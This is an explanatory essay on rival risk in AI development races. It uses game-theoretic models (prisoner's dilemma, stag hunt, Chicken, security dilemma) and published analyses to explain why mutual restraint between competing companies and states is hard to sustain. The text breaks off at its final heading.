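# Rival risk in technology races and why mutual restraint is hard to sustain

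## What is rival risk, and what counts as restraint?

Rival risk is the danger that a party holds back from a technology and a rival takes advantage. The party can be a company or a state, and the technology typically brings money or power to whoever has it while putting other people in danger. Suppose a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models has come to think its next model is unsafe. The tests are incomplete, some of the results worry the staff who ran them, and six more months of work might settle the matter. The company also believes a competitor will release a very similar system in three months, whatever anyone else does. If the company waits, it loses customers and the public is exposed to the dangerous system anyway. If it goes ahead, it releases something it would rather nobody had built.

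Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a company could win an AI race with a system it considers worse than no system at all. It would do so only if it thought a rival's winning system would be even worse.

Rival risk is separate from the danger in the technology itself. If a company's competitor went bankrupt, the company's model would be just as unsafe as before, but the company could take more time before releasing it. Analysts usually divide the technology's own dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that this division tends to capture only the last step before the harm. They give the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected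 the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The last step was an accident, but it happened because of the engineers' incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call dangers of this kind structural, a wider category than rival risk that also includes harms such as job losses and the erosion of privacy.

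Catalogues of AI risk classify competition differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, gives "competitive dynamics" a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats races as an amplifier of other risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competition often works through other mechanisms, such as shortened evaluations or early releases, and does not always reduce safety. The amplifier view seems closer to the truth for the public, because rivalry mostly affects people through skipped tests. For the party that has to decide, however, losing the race is also a harm in itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists defeat as a separate risk, alongside war and the loss of human control over AI.

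Rival risk overlaps with several older ideas. In a race to the bottom, competitors undercut each other's standards. Askell and colleagues describe one company speeding up by spending less on safety. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own safety spending to keep up. The companies end up roughly where they began relative to each other, but with riskier systems. In a security dilemma, a term from international relations, one state's defensive preparations alarm its neighbours into arming. In a collective action problem, all parties would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes that defecting is in its own interest. Askell and colleagues loosened this last definition from a stricter one, which required defecting to be in each party's interest whatever the others did. They require only that it be in each party's interest given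 what that party expects of the others, so a change in expectations could solve the problem.

### What produces rival risk

Rival risk arises when advantage depends on relative position, part of the harm falls on others, and no authority can enforce an agreement between the rivals.

A company would lose little by waiting if a technology were worth as much to its second owner as to its first. Askell and colleagues assume that each company values second place less than first, because an early company can patent its work or keep it secret, win customers who then find it hard to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, because latecomers can draw on the pioneer's research and know more about the market and the law. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

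There is even more reason to doubt the value of a lead in races between states. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that new weapons have always spread rapidly to other nations that could build them, and that AI will spread faster still. On that view, the United States and China are in a contest with no finish line and little reward for a temporary lead. If so, a state has less to fear from waiting than talk of a race suggests. Rival risk remains, however. Askell and colleagues point out that companies also race merely to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small. And a government that wrongly believes a short lead is decisive will act on that belief.

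A company that expects to pay for only part of the damage its product does will spend too little on preventing it, especially when the damage could be catastrophic, since no company can pay out more than it has. The damage may also be a shared disaster, meaning that one party's technology harms its rivals as well as itself. A party's own restraint then protects it much less. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. Firm $i$ earns a profit $\pi(t_i, t_j)$, which rises with the level of its own technology, $t_i$, and falls with the level of its rival's, $t_j$. The chance of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. A firm that stops while its rival carries on therefore gives up profit without lowering the danger, unless the rival responds by stopping too.

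Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and a bad drug harms people other than its maker. Yet drug companies do not normally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive for the company responsible. Industries sometimes police themselves, but even this may require an outside authority. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes and find that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better record than the chemical industry's Responsible Care, possibly because a federal regulator supports the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

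Races between companies and races between states differ most in whether anyone can enforce restraint. Companies in one country share a government and courts, which can set a standard for all of them at once and punish whoever breaks it. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the usual obstacle to domestic regulation is that regulators lack money and competence. States have no legitimate authority above them to regulate them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. Work thought the United States would build them only if its adversaries did and fighting at human speed became a disadvantage. This is an example of rival risk that no court could have removed.

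This contrast is not absolute. AI companies can move abroad, so strict rules in one country may lead governments to compete by offering looser ones. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreement, but acknowledges that foreign competition complicates the case for restraint at home. A shared legal system can also hinder restraint. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from colluding, and Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult without government support. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI models.

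### Kinds of restraint

Restraint means giving up speed, capability or deployment to lower the chance of harm. Racing means developing as fast as possible, even at the expense of safety. A party can compete hard without racing in this sense. In Askell and colleagues' account, companies cooperate when each keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, while still competing on research and products.

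Restraint is unilateral if one party holds back regardless of what the others do. Carlsmith describes two forms. The leader, the party with the more advanced technology, can "burn" its lead by slowing down and using the time for safety work, so a three-month lead allows three months of this before the laggard catches up. A party can also drop out and accept falling behind, perhaps because it refuses to cause a disaster even if someone else will, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on the others. It can then put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use, but whoever stays in the race still poses the danger.

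Conditional restraint depends on what others do. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. OpenAI set a different condition in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

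Restraint is joint when all the parties exercise it, so conditional offers from all of them are not enough. If each of two companies will slow down only after the other has, both can be sincere and neither will slow. One has to go first, or an agreement or a law has to make them slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) addresses roughly this problem. In the statement, 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support work on the tools for slowing down together.

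Restraint varies in how much the parties give up as well as in how many of them join. Stopping halts development temporarily or permanently, while pacing slows it so that safety work keeps up. In Amodei's version of pacing, companies keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Pacing requires participants to give up less than stopping does, which should make it easier to accept, but its terms may be harder to specify. Pacing is a matter of degree, and Askell and colleagues caution that under an unclear agreement there may be no definite line between complying and violating it, so rivals do not know when to respond.

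### The game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, counting everything that party cares about. The table below shows invented payoffs for two companies that each choose between restraint and racing. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair, so A gets 8 if both restrain.

| | B restrains | B races |
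|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the choice that leaves a party best off, given what the other does. A's best response is to match B. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. If B restrains, A gets 8 by restraining and 6 by racing. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every party is making its best response, so nobody gains by changing course alone. This race has two equilibria, one in which both parties restrain and one in which both race.

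If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 6 to 10, racing becomes a dominant strategy, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other party does. The only equilibrium is then for both to race, although both would still prefer the 8 from mutual restraint to the 2 from mutual racing. Game theorists call the original table a stag hunt and the altered one a prisoner's dilemma. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can face either kind of incentive. While the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

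With the original numbers, A's choice turns on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. Call that probability $p$. On average restraint pays A $8p + 0(1-p)$ and racing pays $6p + 2(1-p)$, so restraint is the better choice once $p$ exceeds one half. That figure is A's trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which A's own restraint is its better choice. In general, let $a$ be the payoff when both restrain, $b$ the payoff for restraining alone, $c$ for racing alone and $d$ when both race. If $a$ is greater than $c$ and $d$ is greater than $b$, the threshold is

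$$p^* = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

Askell and colleagues make the same comparison of averages and draw from it five factors that favour cooperation. One is high trust, which is simply a larger $p$. The other four change the payoffs:

- Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth more (raise the 8 to 10).
- Low exposure: restraining alone costs less (raise the 0 to 1).
- Low advantage: racing against a restrained rival gains less (cut the 6 to 4).
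- Shared downside: mutual racing is worse (cut the 2 to 1).

Any one of those changes lowers the threshold in the table from one half to one third. In practice, a fine for neglecting safety makes racing less profitable whether or not the rival races. Customers who pay more for safe products make restraint more profitable, even for a company whose rival races. A close race makes racing more attractive, because a small cut in safety may be enough to take first place.

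If racing is the dominant strategy, A will race even when it is certain that B will show restraint, so reassurance has no effect until the payoffs change. Changing the payoffs can also build trust. If B can see that A now has more to gain from restraint, B has more reason to expect it, and A in turn has more reason to expect B to reciprocate. Trust can fall in the same way if B sees that A has less to gain from restraint.

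The payoffs here are what the parties believe them to be. Carlsmith points out that a party that thinks the danger is imaginary may race regardless of what the others do, and may not even want joint restraint. That party has no collective action problem to solve, and its rivals cannot win it over by promising restraint.

The discount factor is the weight a party gives to a payoff one period away compared with the same payoff now. A company with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values 100 million dollars next year the same as 90 million today. The discount factor matters when the same parties face each other repeatedly, because the gain from racing comes immediately and the rival's retaliation comes later, so an impatient party gives the retaliation little weight. Repetition generally favours restraint, since the parties can build trust early and have a reason to avoid retaliation. Askell and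 colleagues add that if AI advances fast enough, developing it responsibly may be more like a game that the companies play only once.

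## Is a technology race a prisoner's dilemma?

A technology race can be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or another game, depending mostly on how much danger racing creates for everyone. It tends to be a prisoner's dilemma when that danger is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. People who disagree about which game describes AI usually make different assumptions about the danger, the prize for winning, or how bad it would be to lose.

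### A worked example

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each can race or show restraint, which here means pacing itself while still competing. If both race or both show restraint, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.9. Each racer also has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster, independently of the other, and a disaster cuts both companies' payoffs to zero.

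A company that races alone can expect $90(1-p)$, and its restrained rival can expect $10(1-p)$. If both show restraint, each can expect 50. If both race, each can expect $50(1-p)^2$, because they get something only if neither causes a disaster. The table gives one company's payoffs at three levels of risk.

| | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It races alone** | 72 | 45 | 9 |
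| **Both restrain** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Both race** | 32 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| **It restrains alone** | 8 | 5 | 1 |

At $p = 0.2$, a company does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (72 rather than 50) or races (32 rather than 8). Both companies therefore race and get 32 each, although they would get 50 each if both held back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At $p = 0.5$, a company does better by holding back if its rival does (50 rather than 45) and by racing if its rival races (12.5 rather than 5), which makes the game a stag hunt. At $p = 0.9$, a company does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

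The boundaries between these games come from comparing two effects of racing. It raises a company's chance of winning, and it multiplies the chance of avoiding disaster by $1-p$. Against a restrained rival, racing raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8. It therefore pays if

$$1.8(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } p < \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

Against a racing rival, racing raises the chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of 5. It therefore pays if

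$$5(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } p < 0.8.$$

So the game is a prisoner's dilemma below $4/9$ and a stag hunt from there to 0.8, and above 0.8 restraint is dominant.

Mutual racing can be an equilibrium even when disaster is very likely. Two racers have a 75% chance of disaster at $p = 0.5$ and a 96% chance just below $p = 0.8$. A company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because if it held back it would lose nine times out of ten even without a disaster. Which equilibrium the companies reach depends on how much they trust each other.

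The size of the prize doesn't affect these boundaries, because losing and disaster are both worth zero. They depend heavily on how much racing improves the odds of winning. If a racer beat a restrained rival only 60% of the time, the prisoner's dilemma would end at $p = 1/6$ and restraint would become dominant at $p = 0.2$.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a model where firms can change speed at any time. Racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate risk, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high risk.

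### How much danger the second racer adds

In the worked example, the second racer adds slightly less danger than the first. At $p = 0.2$, the first racer raises the chance of disaster from zero to 20%, and the second raises it from 20% to 36%. But a second racer could add more danger than the first, perhaps because society could contain one accident but not two at once. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% with one racer and 60% with two, and a racer has a 60% chance of beating a restrained rival. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

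| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 50, 50 | 36, 54 |
| **A races** | 54, 36 | 20, 20 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each company's best response is the opposite of what its rival does, so in equilibrium one races and the other holds back. A company that is sure of its rival's restraint will race and collect 54, so trust does not lead to mutual restraint. Each company also has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what, since the other will then back down. If both commit to racing, each gets 20.

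Much depends, then, on what a model assumes about the second racer. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, assume that it adds no danger at all. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One country develops AGI first and receives $A$, and the other receives $B$. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability $x$, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

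$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating, which is the increase in a country's chance of coming first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. With the prize and odds of the worked example ($A = 100$, $B = 0$, $x = 0.1$), the gain is 40, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 40. Above 40 it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

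Despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues do not conclude that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. They describe two possible worlds but do not estimate $A$, $B$, $c$ or $x$ to determine which one we live in. They expect countries to keep having reasons to accelerate until they jointly recognise the global risks and have some way to coordinate.

Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both of RAND's worlds, however large $c$ is. A country whose rival accelerates will pay $c$ anyway, so it may as well accelerate too. Even a cost of 1,000, ten times the prize, would not change this. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic within their model, but they acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely. Suppose it adds a further cost $e$, and write $G$ for the gain from accelerating, $(0.5-x)(A-B)$. There are then four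 possibilities:

| | $e$ is less than $G$ | $e$ is more than $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$c$ is less than $G$** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **$c$ is more than $G$** | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |

RAND's model sets $e$ at zero, so it can only produce the games in the left column.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar assumption about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It assumes that the first superintelligence will defeat any later one or stop anyone from building one, so only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If one side is already racing, the other then adds no danger by joining, and racing remains its best response unless disaster is certain. A commenter points out that if the loser's system could also cause disaster, restraint would be the only equilibrium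 across a range of high risks.

It seems more realistic to assume that a second racer adds some danger. A rival close behind gives the leader less time for testing, and the rival's own badly tested system could also fail. The added danger is hard to quantify, and neither RAND's model nor the post includes an estimate.

### What the winner gains

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma usually start from the enormous prize for winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty would be unstable because being months behind on AGI could mean being behind permanently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, also classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In its scenario about autonomous weapons, a country that accelerates alone gains a decisive military edge. The collection classes the adoption of safe practices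 as a stag hunt, but a company deciding whether to adopt them may also be in a capability race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, test how much depends on this prize. They start with the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They first cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of dangers such as preventive war and loss of control, which makes the race worse for everyone but still a prisoner's dilemma. Then they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring the power to dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough, and rivals could steal the leading model or attack the data centres that run it.

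Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But under their payoffs, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (both yield 3) and slightly better if the rival races (1 rather than 0). Any further cut to the payoff for racing alone would make the game a stag hunt. There is good reason to make that cut, because they lower the payoff for mutual racing to account for catastrophic risk but not the payoff for racing alone, although a country that raced alone could presumably lose control of its AI too.

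Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but they still model the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume that states care above all about survival, so a state that is already safe under mutual restraint gains little from dominating its rivals. Racing could also provoke a war, produce a system nobody controls, or give a few people at home enough power to end democracy. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone.

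If the winner gains only survival, even a small chance of disaster makes restraint the best response to a rival's restraint. This argument works well against people who justify racing as self-defence, whom Katzke and Futerman set out to answer. It is weaker against a government that wants dominance for its own sake or a company that wants the profits.

The post allows for a real prize and calculates how much risk would outweigh it. Winning safely is worth $W$, losing to a safe rival is worth $-W$, disaster is worth a negative amount $D$, and if neither side builds superintelligence both get zero. If the winner loses control with probability $q$, a side that builds alone can expect $(1-q)W + qD$. This is worse than mutual restraint once

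$$q > \frac{W}{W + |D|}.$$

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a 10% risk. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that the logic of deterrence would fail for AI unless the chance of doom were well above 50%. That would be correct if disaster were no worse than winning is good. According to the post, most people in charge see disaster as much worse than that, and Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

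A reader objected that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks this way has a very large $W$, and may be in a prisoner's dilemma even at levels of risk that would make most people stop.

The post also uses nuclear weapons to show that one technology can involve two different games. Suppose building them costs 1, and a country that has them can take 2 from a country that does not. A country then gets 1 if only it builds, 0 if neither builds, -1 if both build and -2 if only the other builds, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both countries can retaliate, the decision to use them is a stag hunt. With the post's numbers, a country gets 0 if nobody strikes and -2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, so it prefers peace. But if it expects an attack, it prefers to strike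 too, because it then gets -4 instead of -5.

A technology race may not be a dilemma if the prize is large enough and the risk small enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each in a round if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely. Game theorists call this Deadlock, because both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The game becomes a dilemma only because risk builds up over the rounds. Two players who always act safely expect a total of 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

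### What the loser suffers

The worked example assumes that losing is as bad for a company as a disaster, which makes racing look much better. If the loser kept 50, the prisoner's dilemma would end at $p = 0.21$ instead of 0.44, and restraint would become dominant at 0.27 instead of 0.8. The boundaries would move to the same points if the loser still got nothing but a disaster were worth -100. Both changes lower enmity, meaning that a rival's victory becomes less bad compared with a shared disaster.

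Katzke and Futerman give an example of high enmity. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It also considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would choose differently if it thought a Chinese victory were survivable, or if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back.

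*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium, during which a state can still win safely. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control costs both states $C$. Losing to a safe rival is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the level of enmity, which can vary. For two equally capable states, with $W = 1$ and little uncertainty about how capability translates into victory, the paper's formulas give a prisoner's dilemma if $C$ is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that, restraint is the dominant strategy. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning ($W = 0.7$), the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

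Restraint can be dominant in this model because a restrained state still has some chance of beating a racing one (about 18% with those numbers), and its win would be safe. In RAND's model, by contrast, a single accelerating country causes the full harm no matter who wins.

The leader and the laggard may also face different incentives. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if one state has a lead that would win it the race 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it does better to hold back once $C$ exceeds about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing against a restrained leader until $C$ reaches about 3.6, because racing gives it a chance to overtake. Between those values, the leader holds back and the laggard races. Neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt describes that race, since both assume that the two sides have the same incentives.

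### Whether somebody will deploy anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest conclusion: making the disaster worse does not deter anyone. In this model two states are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs $I$, the system is worth $V$, and it is safe with probability $\pi$. The second state gets a share $S$ of the value, and a disaster costs each of them $D$. The first state to deploy and the one that follows can expect

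$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so the choice between them depends only on the advantage of coming first and the cost of deployment.

Suppose deploying a system lowers a state's payoff by 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 500, and the follower gains nothing from the system. A state prefers leading to following if the system is worth more than 12.5, but it expects a net gain from leading only if the system is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. For a system worth 100, the expected payoff is -30 for leading and -100 for following, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If a disaster lowered each state's payoff by 1,000 instead, the lower boundary would stay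 at 12.5 and the upper one would rise to 262.5.

A state has more reason to race when it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, and a disaster would mean a loss of 500 points, then it has an extra 50 points of reason to go first. This incentive grows with the loss it expects from a disaster.

Tan does not let the states compare leading with an outcome in which neither deploys. If neither deployed and both got zero, each would prefer that to leading at -30. If both raced, with an even chance of deploying first, each would expect -65, which is still better than following at -100. Those are the payoffs of a stag hunt, and Tan's states are stuck in the worse equilibrium, where both race. Tan gives much the same explanation for the difference from RAND's result, which is that RAND's countries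 choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

The cancellation also depends on the assumption that deployment happens at the same time whether a state leads or follows. In Tan's model, a system becomes safer the longer its developer works on it. If one state's restraint gave its rival the confidence to take longer, following would be less dangerous than leading, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

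Tan's own remedies change either the prize or the cost of failure. If the follower got half the value, neither state would have a reason to go first. With the numbers above, a share of about 48% would be enough to stop either state from deploying before it was worthwhile for the two combined. The other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system forfeit twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan accepts is impossible if the disaster is global ruin.

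Many of these models also assume that the two sides agree about the risk. In RAND's model, both countries see the same benefits and dangers, and Roussel and colleagues use a single cost of losing control for both states. Suppose that in the worked example, company A puts $p$ at 0.2 and company B puts it at 0.5. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but if B knows A's estimate, it will race too, even though it expects a 75% chance of disaster. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium only if A's estimate rises above $4/9$.

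## How can rivals who both want restraint end up racing?

Two rivals can both prefer mutual restraint and still race, because each fears that the other will. In the worked example, at a 50% risk of disaster, a company gets 50 if both hold back, 45 if it races alone, 12.5 if both race and 5 if it holds back alone. Let $q$ be the probability that its rival holds back. Restraint is the better choice if

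$$50q + 5(1-q) \ge 45q + 12.5(1-q), \quad \text{that is, if } q \ge 0.6.$$

The company's trust threshold is therefore 60%. If it sees a 55% chance that its rival will hold back, it will race, even though it wants both of them to hold back and thinks its rival probably will.

The threshold depends on how much the company loses from each of two mistakes. If it races against a rival that would have held back, it loses 5 (50 minus 45). If it holds back against a rival that races, it loses 7.5 (12.5 minus 5). The worse it is to fall behind, the larger the second loss and the more the company must trust its rival before holding back.

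| Payoff for holding back alone | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 0 | 71% |
| -50 | 93% |
| -100 | 96% |

A government that believes falling behind means conquest is near the bottom of this table, where a 5% chance that the rival is racing is enough to justify racing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme. Jervis adds that a state that can safely fall behind doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait and see.

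### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether small fears could build on each other until two rational parties attacked. Suppose an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Each further round of "he thinks I think" would seem to make shooting more likely.

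Schelling (1980) shows that if the basic risks are public knowledge and low enough, rivals' fears of each other's fears do not make an attack more likely. Each player gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a surprise attack, 0 if both attack and -0.5 for suffering an attack. Each also has a known probability of attacking even when he shouldn't, through error or irrationality. If that probability is 20% for both, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose peace and each player's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If it is 80% for both, peace is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack for certain. With these payoffs, the switch comes at 50%.

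In the worked example, a company switches from restraint to racing once the known chance that its rival will race regardless passes 40%. If that chance is 39% for each company, both will still choose restraint. If it is 41% for just one of them, the other will race in self-defence, and the first will then race because its rival is racing.

Schelling found that fear can build gradually in people who act on nerves instead of calculation. If a householder's fright makes him more likely to shoot a burglar, and the burglar can see it, each one's fright increases the other's. Schelling also found that one side can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying for its enemy's alarm system, because the enemy then has less reason to strike first.

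### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the parties frighten each other by trying to protect themselves. Jervis gives the example of Britain before the First World War, which needed a large navy to protect its shipping. Britain could also use that navy to seize German colonies and trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. The British often overlooked this. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

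Fear can also keep a government from considering mutual restraint at all. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author recommended building after comparing what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence, each response can be smaller than the build-up that prompted it, and the arms race dies down. If attack is cheaper, each side has to respond quickly and may want to strike first. The second variable is whether a state's neighbours can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.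 If they can, a peaceful state can arm without alarming them, and they can recognise an aggressor by what it buys.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and races are likely | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually be secure together |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but rivals get warning of it | States are secure and have little reason to race |

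Jervis thinks that most of history belongs in the top right cell and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. Europe's leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood this, nobody would have had a reason to strike first.

Offensive and defensive uses of AI seem hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner either repair them or exploit them. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That would help a rival discover the project, but it wouldn't reveal whether the state behind it was acting out of fear or ambition.

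### How a build-up destroys trust

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) shows that a build-up can make even unbiased rivals more suspicious, although leaders who understood the security dilemma might be expected to attribute it to fear. In the model, states may be greedy or may only want security, and each is unsure what the other wants and how frightened the other is.

Some invented numbers show why both uncertainties matter. Suppose company A thinks there is a 20% chance that company B is a committed racer, meaning that B will race whatever A does. If B is not committed, A thinks there is a 20% chance that it will expand its programme out of fear. A therefore puts the chance that B holds back at 64% (80% of 80%), which is just enough for A to hold back too. Then A sees B expand. The probability that B is a committed racer is now

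$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.20} \approx 0.56.$$

A can now be at most 44% sure of B's restraint, so it races. But if A had thought that fear would certainly make even a peaceful B expand, it would have learned nothing from the expansion, and its estimate of the chance that B is not peaceful would have stayed at 20%.

A party that thinks its own good intentions are obvious will interpret a rival's buildup as a sign of hostility when the rival is acting out of fear. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes a 1999 report on South Asia that describes this mistake. People in India often said that Pakistan understood India had no hostile intentions toward it, while many in Pakistan feared that a major Indian attack could threaten their country's survival.

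Holding back can reassure a rival, and Kydd finds that weak states and those facing high costs from arms races and war are especially likely to hold back for that reason. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) identifies when such costly signals succeed. Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, concludes that spirals of distrust are much less likely between two peaceful states than between a peaceful state and an aggressive one. If so, a spiral is some evidence that one of the parties is aggressive.

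### How a small chance of a committed racer spreads

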